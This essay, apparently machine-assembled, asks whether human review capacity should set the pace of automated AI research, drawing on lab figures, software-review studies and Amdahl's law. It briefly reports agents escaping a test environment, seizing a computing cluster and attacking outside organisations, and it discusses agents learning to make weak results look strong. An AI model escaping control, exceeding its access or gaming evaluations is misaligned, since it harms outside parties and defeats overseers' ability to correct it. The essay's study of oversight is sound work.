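# Whether human review capacity should set the pace of automated AI research

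## What would it mean for human review to set the pace of AI research?

In automated AI research, AI agents do most of the research and engineering aimed at better AI systems. These agents are programs built on language models that can carry out long tasks by themselves. They propose the work, run it and interpret the results. Human review means that a person examines a result, a code change or a decision before others build on it. When people did all the research, review roughly kept up, because a colleague could usually read a piece of work in less time than it had taken to produce. Agents have upset that balance, because their output grows quickly while the number of people who can review it carefully grows slowly. This raises the question of whether AI research should go only as fast as people can review it.

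### How much of the work AI does now

The most detailed public figures come from two American companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT). Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a machine-written brief on a Chinese financial site, Anthropic told US securities regulators that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September. The two figures may not count quite the same thing, so the gap between them means little.

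Code is also the part of research that AI took over first, so AI's share of code overstates its share of research. The share of work that AI leads is a better guide. Anthropic set out to measure this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and ran none of it with full autonomy. "Led" here means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude itself did the grading, which is a reason to treat the 26% figure with caution.

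OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so it is a poor measure of how much the agent got done.

It is harder to establish whether all this makes AI improve faster. METR, which evaluates frontier AI systems, examined Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the difference. Outsiders can check this only to a limited extent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,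 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Both companies intend to go further. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The think tank IFP cites that date alongside a January 2026 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors.

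OpenAI describes an automated researcher that works under human supervision, so somebody still has to look at what it produces, while Amodei's prediction doesn't include anyone in that role.

### What people review

Review happens at several levels in a laboratory. The lowest level is code changes, which a person traditionally reads before they are merged. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge, and its engineers spend their time directing and reviewing work instead of writing code themselves.

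Human review also covers experimental results, the level above code. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raises a model's test score by three points. A reviewer would want to know whether the comparison was fair, whether test questions had leaked into the training data, and whether the gain is likely to hold in a much larger model. The score alone doesn't show any of this. Anthropic lists choosing which results to trust among the things people do better than Claude for now.

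Human review also applies to big decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run or release a model. OpenAI says that people still make these decisions and set research priorities. Each decision rests on a great deal of code and many results, so people may not be able to keep up with fast agents even though such decisions are few. If nobody has examined the code and results carefully, the executive who signs off on a release has reviewed only a summary of them.

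Review capacity is the amount of work that the available people can examine at a stated standard of care in a given time. The term is useless without the standard, because any laboratory could then double its capacity by reading half as carefully. The extreme case is nominal review, in which reviewers approve work without really examining it, usually because there is too much to examine.

### The forecast and the proposal

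People who discuss review as a limit on AI research often make one of two quite different claims, and it isn't always clear which.

One meaning is a forecast that, as agents get faster, review will become the step that limits the speed of research, so speeding up any other step will gain little. Anthropic says that if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it, human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development", and that code review is already a bottleneck at the company.

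The other is a proposal that laboratories should adopt a review-based limit, a rule that automated research may go no faster than humans can review it to a stated standard. The rule might cover only capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, or it might also cover alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

Even if human review becomes the bottleneck in AI research, it may be wrong to let it set the pace. A manager may reasonably respond to the delay by hiring, building better tools, or approving the least important changes with little review. Anthropic itself suggests that spotting and fixing bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation has. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies,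 universities and elsewhere. One of them, a professor, predicted that once AI can run whole research cycles, the human will become the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

Conversely, if AI reviewers become good enough that laboratories stop waiting for people, the forecast that human review will limit the pace of research will have failed. But anyone who thinks people should understand the research before the next system is built on it will then want a rule requiring human review to set the pace even more, because nothing else would limit the pace to what people can follow. Where human review already sets the pace without a rule, adding one changes little, at least until somebody finds a way around the review queue.

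Unlike a shortage of chips or electricity, human review slows research only while a laboratory insists on it, because nothing physical stops an agent from building on a result that no person has read. A forecast that review will limit progress is therefore partly a forecast about what laboratories will keep requiring of themselves.

### A laboratory with 400 reviewers

An example makes the choices easier to see. The numbers in it are fictitious and chosen for easy arithmetic.

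A laboratory has 400 reviewers, and each gives 20 hours a week to review. That makes 8,000 hours. Careful review of one result takes 4 hours, so the laboratory can review 2,000 results a week. Its agents produce 20,000. Careful review of everything would take 80,000 hours, or 4,000 reviewers, and hiring another 3,600 people who can judge frontier AI research is not something it can do by next month. That leaves roughly four options:

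- It can cut the agents' output tenfold, to 2,000 results a week, and give each one its four hours. This is the review-based limit.
- It can keep the output and spread the 8,000 hours over all of it, which comes to 24 minutes per result. Some problems will show up in 24 minutes. But this is a tenth of the time that careful review takes, and a good deal of it will be nominal.
- It can examine one result in ten properly and use the other 18,000 unread.
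- It can hand the examining to AI, and have its people read the AI's reports or look only at the cases that the AI flags.

If the agents' output doubles to 40,000 results a week while the staff stays the same, reviewers have 12 minutes for each result instead of 24, or they examine one in twenty instead of one in ten. If AI does the examining, people see an even smaller part of the work directly. Under the review-based limit, the reviewers' workload doesn't change, but the agents produce 38,000 fewer results a week than they could.

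Real laboratories mix these options. In Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, AI does most of the reading. IT之家 reports that the system flags about 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work each week for a closer look, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. That is about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and a far smaller share of everything the agents did. The monitoring checks for dangerous behaviour rather than whether the research is sound, so it isn't full research review, but it gives an idea of how the reading is divided between AI and people.

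### How it differs from other ways of slowing down

Pacing is deliberately managing the speed of frontier AI development by any method. The term came into wider use in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing. IFP fairly criticizes the term as vague enough to cover many policies. A limit based on human review is one of these policies, and it is easy to confuse with three others.

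A pause stops some kind of work outright until a condition is met. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations. OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it tightened its controls. Anthropic points out that a pause needs a trigger, an end and someone to rule on both. A review-based limit instead lets research continue at whatever speed the reviewers can manage, so if the laboratory doubles its review capacity, the permitted speed doubles too.

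A cap on computing power is attractive because inspectors can measure chips and electricity. But it restricts only an input to research, so the amount of output that people must review can still grow. If agents learn to get twice as many results from the same chips, a laboratory can stay under its cap while its reviewers fall further behind every month.

A capability threshold ties action to what a model can do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities, as defined in the company's own safety framework. In the following week, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59.2%, but OpenAI calculated that increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A threshold like this can catch a dangerous model, but it does not constrain a laboratory that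 merges thousands of changes no person has read while its models stay below every threshold.

IFP's version of pacing uses thresholds. If an automated research activity crossed one, policy would encourage companies to move people and computing power away from it, towards safety research or towards spreading the AI that already exists. IFP stresses that AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The same could be true under a limit based on human review, if review got much faster.

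### The main positions

The argument for deliberately keeping the limit is that people can correct a research programme only while they understand it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters, describes two dangers of automating research. People could lose the ability to understand and control the research, and they could have less time to respond to what it produces. Holding research to the speed of human review is meant to address both dangers.

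One reply is that checking a result is easier than producing it. Checking means finding out whether the result is correct, by any method, whether a person or a machine does it. If checking takes a small fraction of the effort of the original work, a modest number of people can keep up with many agents.

Others answer that AI will help with the review by reading, testing, criticising or summarising the work so that a person can judge more of it. This AI-assisted review is part of a wider field called scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided.

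The last reply is that if a laboratory waits for its reviewers, it may fall behind one that doesn't. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push even developers who dislike the consequences to automate as fast as they can.

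## Is human review the slowest step, and would it stay so?

Anthropic supports its forecast about review with figures on how much code its engineers merge. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount merged per day had stayed flat through the company's first four years. But Anthropic warns that counting lines measures quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic suspects that even this was somewhat high.

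None of these figures measures the bottleneck that Anthropic reports in code review, and the company gives no numbers for how long changes wait for a reviewer or how much research the wait delays. The best measurements of review come from ordinary software companies, where the same shift has happened on a much larger scale.

### What happened to review in ordinary software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks what engineering teams do. Firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, so the two economists could compare the change at firms that had just adopted with the change over the same months at firms that hadn't. (Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It works only if the firms would otherwise have moved along similar paths.)

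In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms and about 300 million recorded events, agents raised the number of lines of code engineers wrote by 30%. Pull requests, the sets of changes that colleagues review before they are added to the shared code, rose by 23%. But the number of tasks and projects that firms completed showed no statistically significant rise, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. Meanwhile, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

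A November update covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), a software writer's account of that version, reports larger effects: 44% more lines, 35.7% more pull requests, and 13.7% more completed tasks, the last of borderline significance. The time from submitting a change to getting it approved rose by 56.1%. Firms also moved people into review. Labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

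Woodruff interprets this as evidence that the safeguard works, with reviewers catching bad code and sending it back. The flat bug count fits that interpretation, but reviews could also be taking longer because people struggle to follow code that no colleague wrote. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, which suggests that hiring won't easily clear the queue. New reviewers would have to learn the code before they could add much capacity.

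Review went quite differently at another company, a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after they adopted AI tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase. The paper's more cautious estimate of the increase due to AI use, which excludes the effects of changes across the whole company, is about 1.5-fold.

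Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The company did not hold every pull request for human review, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

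People wrote about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The share of pull requests that got one fell to 21% because the number of pull requests grew faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of pull requests on which nobody commented about quadrupled. Some of those reviewers may have read the change carefully and found nothing to object to. But the median reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month while their silent approvals doubled, which looks a lot like people running out of time.

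Developers reversed no larger a share of merged changes than before, and bug fixes did not become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but caution that these measures miss outages, defects that build up slowly and code that becomes hard to maintain.

Whether review is the slowest step depends a good deal on whether the firm is willing to wait for it. Chen and Stratton's typical firm kept reviewing and finished little extra work, while the company with the doubling target cut back on review and merged twice as much per developer.

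The third large study is weaker evidence about review than its headline numbers make it seem. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the platform where much of the world's software is stored. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were also using AI undetected. With all three generations of tools in use, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions for people to use).

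Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks later in the process, including review. But the biggest drop, from 17.3-fold to 2.5-fold, comes before any colleague has seen the code, so it must reflect the developer's own checking, wordy AI code, or work that never became a proposed change. Lack of demand may explain part of the rest. Many more new apps appeared in the big app stores, yet total use of newly launched apps didn't increase, so some of the software that never shipped may not have been worth releasing.

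*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% called review capacity the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in that answer. But *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) also describes a team at Google whose work shifted from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

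### How far software stands in for AI research

Much of AI research is software engineering, and changes to model-training code go through pull requests like any others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects, output rose while human review comments per line of code fell. Code from automated accounts that run fleets of agents received far fewer such comments per line. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If many researchers work this way, reading code isn't slowing them down, because they have largely stopped doing it.

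Research should be harder to review than ordinary software. If a change to a customer-support program goes wrong, users complain and engineers reverse it, often the same day. But a flaw in a training method can end up inside a model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that fixing it then means retraining, and that nobody may be able to detect it. The reassuring numbers on reversed changes would not include an undetected flaw.

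Other differences make review easier. A lot of research code is run once and then thrown away, so reviewers need to check it only enough to trust the result. Research also has delays that most software development doesn't, such as waiting for a model to train, and reviewers can catch up during them.

The software studies are therefore a decent guide to what happens when output exceeds review capacity: queues lengthen, people move into reviewing, and some organisations allow review standards to fall. But their percentages don't apply to AI laboratories, so the 56.1% increase in review time at Jellyfish's customers doesn't predict how much longer review would take there.

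### What one slow step does to the whole

Anthropic explains its own bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a whole process can speed up when only part of it gets faster.

Let a piece of research take 1 unit of time from start to finish. AI speeds up a share p of that time by a factor s, and leaves the rest alone. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the faster part now takes p/s. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, so the whole process runs faster by a factor of

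1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose review took 10% of the original time and cannot be sped up, while AI makes everything else 20 times faster. The new total is 0.1 + 0.9/20, or 0.145 of the original time, so research goes about 6.9 times as fast. Review now takes up 69% of the total time instead of 10%, even though review is no slower. If AI reduced the time for all other work to zero, review would still take 10% of the original time, so research could go at most 10 times as fast.

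The result depends heavily on how much of the time review took to begin with:

| Review's share of the original time | Overall gain if all other work is 20 times faster | Overall gain if all other work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.5-fold | 50-fold |
| 10% | 6.9-fold | 10-fold |
| 30% | 3.0-fold | 3.3-fold |

In the 10% case, once agents are 20 times faster, halving the review time raises the gain to about 10.5-fold, more than the laboratory would get from infinitely fast agents with review time unchanged. But the formula gives the same gain whether reviewers become twice as fast without losing quality or approve half the results without reading them. Woodruff makes a similar point about managers' dashboards, on which real and sham improvements in review speed look identical.

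This estimate depends mostly on the assumption that every result needs the same review as before, which could easily be wrong in either direction. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, reviewers spent nearly 60% longer on each change once they got to it. If each research result needed 60% more review, the 6.9-fold gain would fall to about 4.9-fold. Which agent did the work also matters. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, found that those from Anthropic's Claude Code were about eight times the median size of the others and waited longer for a first review.

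On the other hand, most experiments fail, and a laboratory that drops an idea because the experiment failed doesn't always need to know exactly why. If only one result in five needed full review and the rest needed none, the gain would be about 15-fold instead of 6.9. (A mistaken failure can still do harm, because it buries an idea that works, so "none" is too generous.)

Amdahl's law also assumes that people who no longer write code or run experiments switch to reviewing. If reviewers are a separate team that is already fully busy, faster agents only lengthen the queue. Demirer and colleagues' model makes this harsher assumption by holding human effort at the later steps fixed. But it lets extra code partly make up for scarce review, to a degree set by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0, extra code is useless without matching review, while at 1 or above, enough code can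 make up for any shortage of review. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25.

When the elasticity σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of code multiplies output at the next step by at most (1 − θ) raised to the power σ/(σ − 1), where θ is the percentage by which that output rises when 1% more material arrives. With σ at 0.25, the power is minus one third. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code raises output by only 26%. If θ is 0.9, output a little more than doubles. Real companies probably fall between this and Amdahl's law, since the firms Chen and Stratton studied did move people into review, but far fewer than the extra code required.

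### Can anyone read a trillion tokens a day?

The numbers so far are for today's companies, where people still direct most of the work. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) concludes that if thousands of agents did research around the clock, no human staff could keep up with reading their output.

A frontier model on current hardware can write about 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a chunk of text, usually a bit shorter than a word). Ten thousand agents would therefore write 10 million tokens a second, or a little under a trillion a day. A thousand researchers who did nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would get through 600 million words a week, or nearly 100 million a day. The agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read, so keeping up would take roughly 10 million full-time readers.

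Each of these inputs is debatable. Agents may run more slowly than assumed, and they sit idle while experiments run, although Lermen expects laboratories to give the spare computing power to other agents. But even at a tenth of the speed and half the hours, the agents would write about 500 times as much as the staff could read. The assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute is also for ordinary prose, and people review unfamiliar training code more slowly than that.

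Lermen also expects the gap to grow. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. If the number of agents grows with it and the number of readers doesn't, the gap will grow from four orders of magnitude to six by September 2030.

Reviewers don't need to read every token an agent produces, because its output is full of failed attempts, error messages and the contents of files it opened. They need to examine the decisions about which results to believe and what to build on them. Some evidence suggests that token counts are a poor measure of those decisions. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. It is hard to believe that researchers were making 50 times as many decisions.

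Bodkin and colleagues offer a better unit, which they call a contribution. A contribution is a meaningful piece of work that a person or team is accountable for and that changes what the organisation makes or believes. Examples include a finished experiment with its conclusion and a new dataset in the training mix. One contribution may contain hundreds of code changes or agent runs.

Lermen's scenario looks very different in these units. Suppose a contribution is what one agent produces in a day. Then 10,000 agents make 70,000 contributions a week, and 1,000 full-time reviewers have 34 minutes for each. That is too little for careful review, but far from hopeless. If a typical contribution takes ten agents a full day, there are 7,000 a week and the reviewers have 5.7 hours for each, more than the four hours careful review took in the earlier example. The amount of agent work per contribution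 matters more here than how fast the agents write, and Lermen's estimate doesn't include it.

Lermen replies that people would then depend on summaries. In 5.7 hours a person can read about 85,000 words, or roughly a ten-thousandth of what the ten agents wrote. Another AI will almost certainly choose which words those are. A reviewer can still ask whether a comparison was fair or demand that an experiment be rerun. But if an agent quietly did something odd halfway through, the reviewer will find out only if it is in the summary.

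The estimate rules out having people read everything, and the gap is so wide that the exact figures hardly matter. People might still be able to review every important decision, at least for the next year or two. If output keeps growing at Lermen's rate of 3.3-fold a year and contributions don't get bigger, the 5.7 hours will fall to 1.7 hours after one year and about half an hour after two.

### Other steps that might be slower

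Human review can set the pace only if nothing else is slower, and many researchers have expected computing power to run short first. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be perhaps 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main obstacle. One said experiments were already waiting for computing power.

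Under Amdahl's law, those guesses imply that between about 5% and 50% of research time goes to work that more thinking can't speed up. The range is wide, the sample is tiny, and the interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research. The basic point still holds, though, because an agent can write an experiment in minutes but must then wait for the model in it to train.

Some interviewees thought that more thinking could get more results from the same chips, for instance by catching bugs, stopping doomed runs early or testing ideas on smaller models. If so, the bottleneck would shift from the chips to whoever has to read those results.

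Another limit is that some steps have to wait for others. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), an economist's report for the research group Epoch AI, argues that doubling the number of researchers doubles progress only if the work divides into useful pieces that can run side by side. Parts of a training run depend on earlier parts. A million agents are also of little use if half of them repeat the others' work.

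Trammell describes three possible outcomes, depending on how quickly laboratories get better at dividing and combining work. If that ability grows at least as fast as the amount of research effort, it doesn't limit progress. If it grows more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but later. If it grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied which case is likely.

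Trammell expects agents to be much easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start from the same knowledge and share logs without years of training. Human reviewers don't have these advantages, so if agents coordinate well, coordination will limit research less while human review capacity stays the same.

A review queue also delays research more when experiments have to happen in order. Ten two-day experiments that each build on the last take 20 days. If each result has to wait two days for a person's approval, the sequence takes 40 days, even if the approval itself takes only an hour. A laboratory can therefore have plenty of review capacity in total and still lose half its speed to waiting. It can avoid the delay by continuing to work during the review, but it then risks having to redo everything that followed a bad result.

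Judgement about what to try may also limit the pace of research, because Anthropic's staff have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. The company tested models' judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and had another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judge whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the choice made by Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

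By that evidence, human judgement was still a constraint in spring 2026. It is hard to separate from review, because the senior people who decide what to run next are often the ones who can tell whether the last result was any good. Agents that choose experiments badly also add to the reviewers' load, because they produce a lot of plausible work that isn't worth reading. If agents get better at choosing, people will have less to decide in advance, and review will be a larger share of their work.

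### When review would bind first

Whether chips or reviewers run out first depends on how much computing each result needs. The fictitious laboratory has 400 reviewers, who can carefully examine 2,000 results a week. If it has 60,000 chips for experiments, it can use about 10 million chip-hours a week. When an average result takes 500 chip-hours, the laboratory can produce 20,000 results a week, and the reviewers can examine a tenth of them. When an average result takes 10,000 chip-hours, it can produce only 1,000, and the reviewers have half their week free. The two limits are equal at 5,000 chip-hours per result.

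Whether human review is the slowest step probably varies within a single laboratory. Code changes, small experiments, and new ways of prompting or equipping an existing model need little computing time, so review is likely to be the slowest step for them if people do it properly. A large training run can occupy much of a company's hardware for weeks, so a few days of careful review beforehand would add relatively little time.

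Whether review will be the slowest step depends on how laboratories use additional chips. If computing power grows 3.3-fold in a year and they use it to run 3.3 times as many experiments of the same size, reviewers will fall behind. If they instead make each experiment 3.3 times as large, the number of results and the reviewers' workload will stay the same. More efficient training methods would let agents get more results from the same chips, which would again make review more likely to be the slowest step.

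All of this assumes that the laboratory keeps its standard of review fixed, and it will face considerable pressure to relax it. Chen and Stratton's November version includes a simulation of the next five years. If review stays at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, leaving firms with about 2.8 times as much software as in the slower case. The exact figures deserve little trust because the technology is so new, but a manager doesn't need them to see that waiting for reviewers holds back output.

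*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that it is unstable to have agents write code while people must still review it, and that AI should take over the reviewing too. That may well happen soon for routine code, but for research results it depends on whether AI reviewers can be trusted with the judgements that people now make. Until then, human review will be the slowest step mainly in work that is quick to produce, and only at laboratories that refuse to skip it.

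## Why might the limit be kept on purpose?

A laboratory that makes its agents wait for human reviewers does less research than it could. There are four arguments for accepting that loss, and they rest on different premises, so someone can accept one and reject the rest. They concern how reviewers' attention changes as output grows, how errors pass from one model to the next, which mistakes people can undo, and whether people can steer research they no longer understand.

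### More output, less scrutiny

If agents produce ten times as much and the number of reviewers stays the same, each result gets about a tenth of the scrutiny. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs per period, L is the reviewer time each needs at the required standard, and C is the reviewer time available. Once V × L exceeds C, reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. If a share p of outputs contain an error and reviewers catch a share d of those, Vp(1 − d) errors get through.

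Suppose 5% of results at the fictitious laboratory with 400 reviewers are wrong, and that a four-hour review catches 80% of the wrong ones while a 24-minute review catches 20%. At 2,000 results a week, reviewers can spend four hours on each, and they miss 20 of the 100 wrong ones. At 20,000 a week, they have only 24 minutes for each and miss 800 of 1,000, so a tenfold rise in output produces a fortyfold rise in undetected errors. But managers can count only the errors that reviewers catch, which rise from 80 a week to 200, so they might well conclude that review has improved.

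Those catch rates are invented, but there is evidence that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. The doubling of silent approvals at the software company He and colleagues studied fits this pattern.

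If the review load grows by a steady percentage each year while capacity grows in a straight line, hiring more reviewers can delay the point at which the load exceeds capacity but can't prevent it, however much spare capacity there was at the start. With capacity otherwise fixed, multiplying it by κ delays that point by ln κ / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate of the load. Doubling the number of reviewers therefore adds 2.6 years if the load grows 30% a year, but only seven months if it multiplies by 3.3 each year, the rate Lermen uses to project agents' output. At that faster rate, tools that let every reviewer handle 20 times as much would add two and a half years.

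Slowing the growth of the load does more, because the growth rate is in the denominator. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. (Even a cap on the number of results may not be enough, since the results can get longer and harder to review.)

Naito's argument is weakest where it assumes that review capacity grows linearly. If AI tools make capacity grow by a percentage each year, the load overtakes it only by growing at a higher rate. Naito answers that an AI checker that is sometimes wrong needs checking too, and that a person who approves work because the checker passed it has certified something nobody reviewed. This is a fair point about accountability, but it doesn't show that AI-assisted review would catch fewer errors than overworked people do. Naito also presents the inequality between load and capacity as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

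Naito also rejects the idea that nominal review is acceptable if AI makes fewer mistakes than people. If output grows tenfold while the error rate halves, there are five times as many errors. That increase matters a great deal if each error could be a disaster, but if an error only wastes an afternoon of computing time, a laboratory would be right to take the extra output.

In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher describes the same choice in open-source software. Ronacher argues that when one part of a process becomes dramatically faster, people need to limit what goes into it. One project, Pi, automatically closes proposed code changes unless they come from trusted contributors. The alternative is to let machines write the code and other machines review it, while people rubber-stamp the results in the morning. Ronacher finds that prospect unappealing but admits to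 not knowing what to do if the speed keeps rising.

Ronacher wants to keep people involved because machines can't be held responsible. As long as a person answers for the work, that person has to understand it and will remain a bottleneck. When review is only nominal, the reviewer still gets the blame but no longer has any real control. Naito calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from the researcher Elish.

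### Having time is not the same as paying attention

People who watch a competent automated process tend to stop double-checking it after the first few rounds without problems. Lermen cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that documents this complacency in automation outside AI, and expects it to be worse in AI research because the work is hard to spot-check. Naito adds that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Naito also cites Bainbridge's older observation that automation leaves people with the tasks that suit them least: monitoring a system that usually works, and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way.

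Some evidence suggests this happens with generative AI as well. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show that the confidence caused the lower effort.

Complacency is a problem for supporters of a review-based limit. A rule can set aside four hours of a reviewer's time for each result, but it can't make the reviewer check carefully, and reviewers will be more tempted to skim as agents become more reliable. Capping output therefore removes lack of time as a cause of superficial review, but not complacency. A laboratory that took the limit seriously would also have to test its reviewers, perhaps by planting errors to see whether they find them.

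### How a laboratory differs from a journal

Much of the evidence about overloaded reviewers comes from academic publishing, where AI has made papers much easier to write. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) counted 47,127 mathematics listings on the preprint server arXiv from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. Reviewers were already hard to find before this surge. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites industry data in which researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

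Achim's economic model shows how these two trends could reinforce each other. Researchers know how good their own work is, while the editor sees only how ambitious it looks. Ambitious-looking work used to be hard to produce, which discouraged weaker researchers from imitating it, but AI makes it easy to imitate. The editor can respond by demanding even more ambitious papers, which take longer to review, or by giving up on telling strong work from weak. Reviewers then spend more of their time on weak papers, find the job less worthwhile and do less of it. Beyond a certain point, making research easier to produce no longer increases verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

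Most of this doesn't carry over to a laboratory. Its reviewers are employees, so managers can assign them to review. Its submissions come from its own agents, so it can reduce the flow whenever it likes. Naito's argument applies only where anyone can submit. A laboratory is more like a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis, a case Naito explicitly excludes because the hospital controls its caseload.

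A laboratory can also read its agents' logs and rerun their experiments. In Achim's model, making research easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge if the editor could see quality directly. But agents trained to score well may learn to make weak results look strong, which would leave the laboratory, like the editor, partly unable to see quality directly. The laboratory's reviewers also work for the company that wants the results, whereas a journal's referees rarely do.

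So a laboratory has less need of a formal cap than a journal does, and less excuse for overloading its reviewers. It could also review selectively. Celik and Al-Hashimi use "verification debt" to mean the checking people still have to do before they can rely on a result. In their account, researchers can explore an unexamined idea without creating debt, which begins when somebody uses the idea to support a later claim or decision. They propose decision gates, at which people examine the claims that the next stage of research depends on, or an accountable person openly accepts the remaining debt.

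This weakens the case for slowing the agents. The fictitious laboratory could let them produce 20,000 results a week as long as it built on only the 2,000 that its people had examined. Doing so would waste a lot of computing power, and someone would still have to choose the 2,000. But the limit would apply to what the laboratory uses rather than what its agents produce, and most of the danger comes from using unexamined results.

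### Errors that pass into the next model

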